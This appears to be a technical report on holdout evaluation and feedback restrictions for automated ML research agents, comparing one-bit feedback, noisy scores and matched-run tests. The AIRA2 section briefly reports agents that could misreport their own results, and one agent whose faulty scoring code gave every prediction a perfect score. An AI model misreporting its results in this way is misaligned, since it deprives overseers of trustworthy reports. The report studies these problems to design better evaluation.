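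An exploratory bin-packing experiment compared keeping the incumbent's stored score with re-scoring it. With batches of one problem, the stored score overstated the final program's quality by 1.5 points. In the second half of each run, the search using stored scores accepted no changes, while the re-scored search accepted about eight. Yet the final programs were almost equally good, at 95.03% and 95.05%. With batches of 64, the re-scored search finished 0.07 points ahead.

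The simulation had favoured storing scores, and the difference may come from how the two searches used their test problems. The re-scored search tested both programs on the same batch, so differences in difficulty cancelled out. The stored score came from an earlier batch, which made the noise in each comparison nearly twice as large. When Li added this extra noise to the simulated stored scores, their advantage mostly disappeared for the first 500 evaluations.

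Adding fresh noise to scores on a fixed holdout doesn't create this handicap, because every candidate is tested on the same questions. In that case, the original simulation is probably the better guide, and storing the incumbent's score may be better for a long run. The search still shouldn't use the stored score to report its progress.

### One-bit answers on eight tasks

In Li's searches, every comparison could be wrong. Bertran and colleagues tested the opposite case, in which the evaluator compares exact scores and reports only which is better. They ran research agents on eight tasks:

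| Task | Training examples | Holdout examples |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting income from census data (Folktables) | 150,000 | 50,000 |
| Classifying synthetic gene-expression data | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 67,000 | 20,000 |
| Classifying small images (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Classifying photographs (ImageNet) | 1.28 million | 25,000 |
| Generating images (CIFAR-100) | 50,000 | 5,000 |
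| Predicting which answer people prefer (HH-RLHF) | 160,000 | 5,000 |
| Modelling text (WikiText-103) | 100 million tokens | 5 million tokens |

Each agent was a Claude Opus model working in a loop adapted from autoresearch. GPU training runs were limited to 5 to 10 minutes. One group saw the exact score of each submission, while the other saw only whether the submission had beaten the best so far. The second group was allowed at most 50 queries and seven improvements, the limits on which the one-bit guarantee depends. Each group made three runs per task.

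The agents with one-bit feedback matched or slightly outperformed those with numerical scores on untouched data in all eight tasks. Bertran and colleagues conclude that much of the useful information in a score is coarse, because agents often choose between very different strategies with large effects.

The accuracy results support this explanation. On the sentiment task, the first model in a run with numerical scores reached 90.5% on untouched data. The final model in the one-bit run shown in the paper reached 94.3% on the holdout after three further improvements, an average gain of about 1.25 points each. If successive models disagreed on 5% of the 20,000 holdout examples, the paired standard error would be 0.16 points, about an eighth of a typical improvement. On the gene-expression task, accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. Comparisons between models this far apart are almost always correct.

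Another experiment in the same paper also suggests that a few large choices matter most. Bertran and colleagues had a language model summarize each successful strategy in at most 32 tokens, or roughly two dozen words. New agents received only the summary and the training data. For 38 of 41 strategies, they beat the original result or came within 5% of it in relative terms. For a text model with about 30 non-default settings, a 16-token summary caused no loss of performance, but an 8-token summary did. If success depended on many fine adjustments, such short summaries would probably have reduced performance more.

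The one-bit result is weaker evidence about a search that has already made the large improvements and is looking for gains of 0.1 points. It also doesn't cover noisy comparisons or an acceptance threshold.

A modest loss could easily go undetected with three runs per group. If similar runs had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between two three-run averages would have a standard error of 0.4 points, enough to hide a true loss of half a point on one task. The agreement across eight tasks makes a large general loss unlikely, but the paper presents the comparison as curves and doesn't estimate how large a loss the data could rule out.

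The agents may also have had a better source of feedback than the single bit. They could read and use all the training data, so an agent could have set aside 10% of it and calculated exact scores on that part. For the sentiment task, that would have been 6,700 labelled examples. The searching agents' instructions didn't forbid this. Bertran and colleagues don't report whether any agent did it, and readers can't tell from the published instructions and results.

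Such a split would not weaken their guarantee, which holds however the agent uses the training data. But it would change what the comparison means, because an agent with its own numerical scores needs the evaluator only to confirm its choices, while an agent without them has to plan its next experiment from yes-or-no answers.

The paper had no third group of agents that searched without any holdout feedback, which would have shown how much the single bit contributed. Its closest comparison used agents that received the training data but no strategy, and they did about as well as the first model in an ordinary search. But these agents had instructions not to tune settings and to stop after at most three attempts, so their results don't show what a full search could achieve with training data alone.

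These objections matter less to an evaluator whose agents have plenty of training data. Such agents can make their own splits in ordinary use too, so the experiment realistically tests what they lose. The result may not carry over to a task with little training data or one where only the evaluator can measure success.

### Fixed and hidden evaluation in AIRA2

Experiments with AIRA2, Meta's research agent, show the damage from unreliable scores. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran it on 30 past Kaggle competitions, with three 72-hour runs per competition. They measured success by percentile rank, the agent's simulated position on the competition's leaderboard, where 100 is first place.

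In the full system, a separate program scored every solution on the same hidden examples, and a second hidden set determined the final choice. In the comparison version, agents chose their own validation method, split the data themselves and reported their own scores.

| Percentile rank after | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, hidden evaluation | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Self-reported evaluation | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
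| Difference | 16.5 | 15.0 | 19.7 |

The full system kept improving to the end, while the comparison version made no progress after the first day. This report puts the full system's advantage at 15.0 points at 24 hours and 19.7 at 72 hours, calculated from the paper's table of main results, which lists standard errors of about 4 points for each average. The paper's text cites a graph and gives 13.0 and 18.4 points instead, without explaining the discrepancy. Both pairs of figures support the same conclusion.

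Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute the stalled progress to evaluation noise rather than overfitting. When agents choose their own splits, a solution can win because its validation examples happened to be easy. When the final solution was chosen by its score on the fixed search set, test results kept improving as the search went on, whereas overfitting to that set should have made them steadily worse. Choosing on the second hidden set instead made little difference.

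This is good evidence against severe overfitting to the fixed set. It doesn't show that random variation alone caused the loss in the comparison version, because that version also allowed agents to misreport their results and use faulty evaluation code. In a competition about chatbot preferences, for example, one agent's code compared text labels with numbers, so the scoring function returned a perfect loss of 0 for any predictions. A search that relies on such a score will never replace the solution, because no other solution can score better.

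Averaging repeated scores would reduce the noise from random splits, but it would not fix this bug. To isolate the effect of noise, an experiment would have to use the same external evaluator in both versions and change only the examples it uses to score each solution. The large gap after three hours also suggests that the comparison version's problems began well before the search had run long enough to overfit.

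AIRA2 may also depend less on exact scores because of how it chooses its next starting point. It ranks all the solutions so far and picks one at random, favoring better ranks. With its settings and a population of ten, the best solution has a 45% chance of being picked and the second best has 27%. A solution that ranks first because of a lucky score therefore doesn't block all work on the others, as it can in a keep-if-better search. The size of its lead doesn't affect this choice, although the agents do see the scores.

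### Coarse but correct, or precise but unreliable

The one-bit agents did well with very little information from the evaluator, while the self-reporting agents did badly with detailed scores. These results are compatible because a score's precision doesn't determine whether it ranks two candidates correctly.

Suppose a change raises true accuracy from 71.0% to 71.5%, and the old and new versions disagree on 5% of examples. The table shows how often each kind of feedback would rank the new version higher.

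| Feedback | Chance of ranking the better version first |
|---|---|
| One bit, exact comparison on 20,000 fixed examples | 99.9% |
| Full scores, each from a different random set of 2,000 examples | 64% |
| Full scores on the 20,000 fixed examples, each with 1 point of fresh noise | 64% |
| One bit, based on those noisy scores | 64% |

The exact one-bit answer omits the size of the gain but almost always gives its direction correctly. The scores from the separate sets of 2,000 examples have several decimal places, but the difference between them has a standard error of about 1.4 points. More than a third of the time, a search using those scores would accept a change that lowered accuracy by half a point.

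A keep-if-better rule checks only whether a change improved the score, so reducing exact scores to one bit doesn't affect which changes it keeps. But the agent no longer sees whether a change gained 3 points or 0.03, which could help it decide what to try next. The results of Bertran and colleagues suggest that this loss is small for capable agents with ample training data. Noise, by contrast, makes the search keep the wrong version and gives the agent misleading evidence about which ideas work.

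Neither experiment tested an evaluator that deliberately adds noise to exact scores. Li's bin-packing searches come closest, because the true quality of every program was known and only the size of the random batch changed. But the noise in those searches came from the choice of test problems and wasn't added to prevent overfitting.

An exact comparison helps less as the search approaches its limit, where a true gain of 0.1 points can be smaller than the paired error. Full scores would rank two such versions in the same order as the comparison does, but they would also show that the lead was small enough to be luck. An agent with full scores could then retrain both versions before deciding, whereas an agent that sees only "improved" can't tell that gain from one of 3 points.

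## Testing what a restriction costs and recovering lost progress

The formulas for how much a restriction slows a search assume bell curves, independent errors and a steady mix of candidates. An evaluator can check their predictions by running the same search several times with exact scores and several times with restricted ones. Repeating a loop of several hundred experiments takes a lot of compute, and a handful of runs can detect only a large loss of progress.

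### Matched runs

A matched-run test has five steps:

1. Choose data that the real search will not use, such as a similar task or a separate part of the holdout. The runs with exact scores expose this data, and their logs could carry the information into the real search.
2. Before starting, fix the number of runs, the number of experiments in each run and a target accuracy.
3. Start every run from the same code, with no memory of other runs. Give half of them exact scores and the other half restricted feedback, and change nothing else.
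4. After the runs have ended, score every incumbent on untouched data.
5. Record how many experiments each run needed before its incumbent reached the target.

The last two steps use the incumbent rather than the best candidate the run tried, because a search with noisy scores may find a good candidate and then discard it.

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design to compare six research agents on 18 tasks. Every run gets 100 steps, each a single execution of the validation command, so the limit doesn't restrict how long an agent can think between experiments. The benchmark then tests the version with the best validation score once on held-out data. Bertran and colleagues matched their one-bit and full-score runs in a similar way, though it is unclear whether the budgets were equal. Their one-bit agents could make at most 50 queries, while the paper describes full-score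 runs of up to several hundred iterations.

Ranking runs by the scores they optimized can give the wrong order. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, ran three agent searches, 661 experiments in total, for better ways to combine economists' growth forecasts. On the data they searched, all three had lower errors than a simple average, by 14%, 49% and 19%. On later data that Shin added after the searches ended, the first two still had lower errors, by 5% and 19%, but the third did 9% worse than the average. The later data covered only 36 quarters, including the pandemic, so a changed economy may explain part of the failure.

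Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016), in *COCO*, argue for reporting results as the number of evaluations needed to reach a target. A threefold slowdown means the same on any task, whereas half a point of accuracy may be easy to gain on one task and hard on another. One reasonable target is the typical accuracy of exact-score runs halfway through their budget.

Some runs will never reach the target. *Switching between Numerical Black-box Optimization Algorithms with Warm-starting Policies* (2022) gives the usual way to include them:

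Expected running time = experiments used in all runs / number of runs that reached the target

The expected running time is the total number of experiments across all runs, divided by the number of runs that reached the target. Experiments made after a run reaches the target don't count. Suppose three runs with exact scores reach it after 150, 210 and 240 experiments, which gives an expected running time of 200. With restricted scores, two runs reach it after 300 and 420 experiments, and a third fails after 500. The expected running time is then 1,220/2 = 610, about three times as long. The formula assumes that the searcher restarts after a failure. If no restricted run succeeds, the test gives only a lower limit on the slowdown.

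### How many runs to make

Suppose final accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of *s*, and each condition has *n* runs. By the normal approximation, a test at the usual 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of:

(1.96 + 0.84) · *s* · √(2/*n*) ≈ 3.96 · *s*/√*n*

| Runs per condition | Smallest difference detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 standard deviations |
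| 5 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1.3 |
| 16 | 1.0 |
| 63 | 0.5 |

The first row is optimistic, because a t-test needs a difference of about 3.1 standard deviations if the evaluator also has to estimate the standard deviation from the same six runs. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) warns that such calculations can be wrong when results don't meet the test's assumptions.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of 12 coding-agent setups ten times on 500 software tasks. The standard deviation of the scores between runs was between 0.7 and 1.8 points. At the median of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 runs per agent, and a 1-point difference takes 36.

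Results can vary widely between runs of the same search. On one continual-learning task in FML-bench, autoresearch improved the normalized test score by 0.375 on average over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.230. With three runs per condition, an experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.53, more than the whole improvement. On a fairness task, the standard deviation was only 0.001.

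Pairing the runs can reduce the number needed. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a pilot of about 10 seeds to estimate *s_d*, the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. If Δ is the smallest loss worth detecting, about 7.85 · (*s_d*/Δ)² pairs are needed.

This works well for random search, because the evaluator can score the same candidates under both rules, but it does little for research agents. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs of the same agent on the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of their text, even with random sampling turned off, and often followed different strategies from then on.

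Researchers who find no significant difference should report how large a loss their test can't rule out. With three runs per condition, the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.6 standard deviations on either side of the observed difference.

### More experiments or more runs

Results from short runs may not hold for long ones. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, tested three strategies that use a language model to evolve programs. They ran each one 40 times on five tasks, with 200 iterations per run. On a task about sending data cheaply between cloud regions, the ranking depended on how many runs a user could afford:

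| Strategy | Expected score from one run | Best score from 40 runs |
|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 |

EvoX was the worst choice for a single run but the best for 40 runs. Each strategy's result in the right-hand column depends on one exceptional run, so the ranking there is less certain than it appears.

The best way to divide a budget also varied. With a tenth of the full budget on a task about scheduling requests to language models, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 iterations, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22 iterations.

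Oved and colleagues did not test restricted feedback, but how much a restriction hurts performance could depend on the budget in the same way. The AIRA2 experiments show that the loss from changing a search can grow or shrink as runs get longer. When Hambardzumyan and colleagues stopped their agents from building on earlier solutions, the loss grew from 5.2 percentile points after three hours to 10.8 after 72, but it shrank from 5.5 points to 2.3 when they instead limited agents to a single response per step.

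A matched-run test should use the same budget as the real search and report the difference at several points during the search. If the user will keep the best of several runs, the test should compare the best of that many runs under each condition.

### Replaying logged scores

Replaying a log of exact scores takes much less compute than new runs. The evaluator adds noise to the scores or rounds them, then works out which candidate the search would have chosen. Kuo and colleagues trained 128 configurations on each dataset, then simulated 100 random searches by drawing 16 of those configurations for each. Oved and colleagues used their 40 logged runs to calculate the expected result for any smaller number of runs or iterations.

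For random search, replay gives the right answer because the scores don't affect which candidates the search proposes. Replaying successive halving requires a fuller log, with scores at every stage for all configurations, including those the original search dropped.

If an agent builds on its incumbent, a replay stops being valid once the restriction would change a decision. Suppose the original run accepted candidate 13, but its rounded score would have tied with the incumbent's. The restricted search would have rejected candidate 13, so it would not have run candidate 14, which modifies it, or the later experiments in the log. If the restriction would reverse 2% of decisions, only about 13% of replays remain valid for 100 experiments.

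Replay could underestimate a restriction's harm because it leaves out the damage from building on a worse incumbent, or overestimate it because it leaves out the agent's ability to adapt, for example by trying larger changes or returning to a rejected idea. It is still useful for counting how many decisions a restriction would have reversed and finding the first one. If a rule reverses half the important decisions, an evaluator can discard it without doing any new runs.

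### Signs that a restriction is too strong

An evaluator who privately records exact scores can see problems that are hidden from the search, such as many ties or "no" answers for candidates that beat the incumbent by more than two paired standard errors.

Another warning sign is an incumbent that scores lower when the evaluator retrains it. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) tested ways for a system to improve its own detection of faked medical images. The best configuration scored 87.0 in its first run, but 76.5 and 74.5 in two further runs. The paper reports an average of 79.3, about the same as for a system that learned nothing. That average includes the lucky first run that led the researchers to pick the configuration. The two later runs alone average 75.5.

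Some decline in scores on retesting is normal, because a search tends to select candidates whose scores were lucky. The evaluator can retrain several past incumbents alongside the versions they replaced. If the incumbents score better only about half the time, the search has been choosing almost at random.

Slowing progress is harder to interpret. According to *Rehearse* (2026), the share of an agent's changes that improved the result fell from 70% in the first two iterations to 43% from the sixth onwards in one set of logs, and the average size of those improvements fell from 3.6% to 0.3%. A rounding step that hides few improvements at the start of such a run could therefore hide nearly all of them later.

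Zou and colleagues built an agent that starts with keep-if-better search and switches to exploring several branches when the validation score stops improving. Its average improvement was 0.208, compared with 0.192 for autoresearch. However, when an agent with restricted feedback stalls, it can't tell whether it has run out of good ideas or is making small gains that the restricted scores don't show. If the exact scores show that rejected candidates were clearly better than the incumbent, the restriction caused the stall.

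The evaluator should make these checks during the test runs or after the real search. Loosening a restriction during the real search based on the exact scores would leak information about the holdout into the search and invalidate the one-bit guarantee.

### Remedies and what they cost in protection

| Remedy | Extra holdout queries | Effect on protection |
|---|---|---|
| Average four noisy answers | three per candidate | same as halving the noise |
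| Add noise to the difference between two scores | none | weaker, unless the noise increases |
| Use a private split of the training data | none, and usually fewer | none, or stronger |
| Tune on proxy data | none | none |
| Test several changes together | fewer | stronger |
| Re-score only the finalists | one per finalist | small |

Averaging repeated scores for the same model reduces only the evaluator's noise. *Memory or a Clock?* gives a formula for the variance of an average score, with separate terms for training seeds, test cases and repeated evaluations. Further evaluations shrink only the last term. With seed variation of 0.28 points and added noise of 0.5 points, a single score has a total error of 0.57 points. Averaging four scores for the same model reduces the error to 0.38. Training the recipe twice and scoring each model once reduces it to 0.41, which requires another training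 run but only two queries instead of four.

An evaluator can also subtract the two exact scores and add noise once to the difference. This reduces the noise in the comparison by a factor of √2 compared with adding it to each score. But one holdout example can change the difference by twice as much as it can change a single score. Under differential privacy, the evaluator has to increase the noise by a factor of √2 to give the same guarantee, which cancels the gain.

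Giving an agent more detail, such as separate answers for several groups of examples, can weaken the guarantee on the evaluator's error. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) points out that with multiple rankings, many more submissions can rank first in at least one. If a one-bit evaluator kept five separate records, the logarithm in its error bound would be up to about five times as large, so the guaranteed error would roughly double.

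With a private split, the agent sets aside part of its training data and uses exact scores on that part for routine choices. It then submits only promising candidates to the holdout. The agent may overfit the split, but testing on the holdout can still rule out the resulting candidates. The main drawback is having less data to train on.

Proxy data comes from a similar task whose scores need no protection. Kuo and colleagues ran random search on a public dataset, then used the best settings to train one model on the private data. Settings transferred well between their two image datasets and between their two text datasets, with results competitive with tuning on the private data without noise. A badly matched proxy could be worse than choosing settings at random. Under heavy privacy noise, however, even settings chosen on text data worked better for an image classifier than settings chosen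 using its own noisy scores.

In the best-of-*K* formula, the gain from picking the top candidate is proportional to the correlation between the scores used and true performance, so a proxy would choose better candidates than the noisy scores if its correlation were higher. With a candidate spread of 0.5 points, existing noise of 0.3 and added noise of 0.5, the proxy's correlation would have to exceed 0.65. If the added noise were 1 point, a correlation above 0.43 would be enough. The experiments by Kuo and colleagues tuned five settings of small networks, so they are weak evidence of whether an agent's changes to training code would transfer as well.

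Bundling lets several small improvements pass together, but neutral or harmful changes may pass with them. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes an agent that takes an accepted configuration, reverses one change at a time and remeasures the result. An agent with a private split could do this without querying the holdout.

The same agent ranks its candidates at the end and retrains the top few with new seeds. It credits an improvement only if the gain is large compared with the variation between seeds. Re-scoring the incumbent at every step takes far more compute, and it also slowed progress in Li's simulations. If the evaluator scores ten finalists on 5,000 examples that the search has never queried, the bound for a fixed list puts all ten scores within 2.4 points of their true values.

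### Choosing feedback for 500 experiments

Suppose a research agent will run 500 experiments on a classifier that starts at 90% accuracy, and the holdout has 10,000 examples. Each changed version disagrees with the incumbent on 2% of them, so the paired error is 0.14 points. The changes have these effects:

| Effect on true accuracy | Number of changes |
|---|---|
| lowers it by 0.5 points | 300 |
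| lowers it by 0.1 points | 100 |
| none | 70 |
| raises it by 0.1 points | 24 |
| raises it by 0.5 points | 6 |

The company will deploy the trained model itself, so a lucky training seed counts as a real improvement. The calculation assumes that gains add up and that the sampling errors of successive comparisons are independent.

The evaluator is considering three restrictions:

- Add fresh noise of 0.3 points to every score, including the incumbent's at each comparison.
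- Round every score to the nearest 0.5 points.
- Answer only whether a candidate beats the incumbent by at least 0.28 points, and stop after 20 improvements.

The agent does best by requiring a gain of about 0.14 points when scores are exact, but it needs a margin of about 0.9 points to keep out harmful changes when they are noisy.

| Feedback | Expected gain in true accuracy | Experiments to gain 2 points | Guaranteed error |
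|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | 3.5 points | 290 | ±48 points |
| Noise of 0.3 points | 0.4 | 2,600 | ±48 |
| Rounded to 0.5 points | about 2.2 | 450 | ±36 |
| One bit, 0.28-point margin | 3.0 | 330 | ±6.5 |

The guarantees come from counting the possible sequences of answers, as in the proof for the one-bit ladder. An exact score can take 10,001 values and a rounded score can take 201, so 500 answers of either kind allow an enormous number of sequences. Noisy scores can't reveal more than exact scores, but noise this small doesn't improve the guarantee.

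The noise reduces this search's progress by nearly 90%, although the same noise reduced random search's progress by only about 11% in the earlier example. Random search uses the scores to make one choice at the end, whereas this agent has to reject 300 clearly harmful changes, and a margin wide enough to do that also rejects four out of five large gains. Averaging four answers for each score would let the agent lower its margin to about 0.3 points and raise the expected gain to about 2.2 points, but it would take four times as many queries.

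Rounding keeps roughly 70% of the large gains, because they are the same size as the rounding step, but it hides nearly all the small ones. The guarantee for rounding is too weak to be useful.

The one-bit rule leads to the same decisions as exact scores with the same margin. The search loses half a point because the 0.28-point margin rejects most small gains. Lowering the margin to 0.14 would recover that half point, but the search would record about 32 improvements. Raising the limit to 40 to allow for them would widen the guaranteed error to ±8.4 points.

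A matched-run test would help with only part of this decision. If each experiment has an independent 1.2% chance of a large gain, luck alone makes final accuracy vary between runs by about 1.2 points. Three runs per condition could then detect a 2.8-point loss, which is enough to rule out the noisy scores, but detecting the half-point difference between exact scores and the one-bit rule would take more than 90 runs of each.

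Screening changes on a private split of the training data removes most of the remaining conflict between making progress and protecting the holdout. Suppose the agent sets aside 5,000 labelled training examples and submits only changes that improve its score on them. About 90 of the 500 candidates would reach the holdout. The evaluator could then lower the one-bit margin to 0.14 points and set limits of 120 queries and 30 improvements. The expected gain is 3.5 points, ignoring the effect of training on less data, and the guaranteed error bound is ±5.9 points. Both figures are better than those for the one-bit rule without a split.

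An agent that used both exact holdout scores and the split would gain about 3.8 points. With the restriction, the agent gains 0.3 points less and needs about 25 more experiments to gain 2 points. With the split but no holdout feedback, it would gain about 2.8 points.

With these numbers, the evaluator should choose one-bit feedback with a 0.14-point margin and require the agent to use a private split. If the agent could spare only 500 labelled examples, the paired error on the split would be 0.63 points, too large to screen candidates reliably. One-bit feedback with a 0.28-point margin and no split would then be better.
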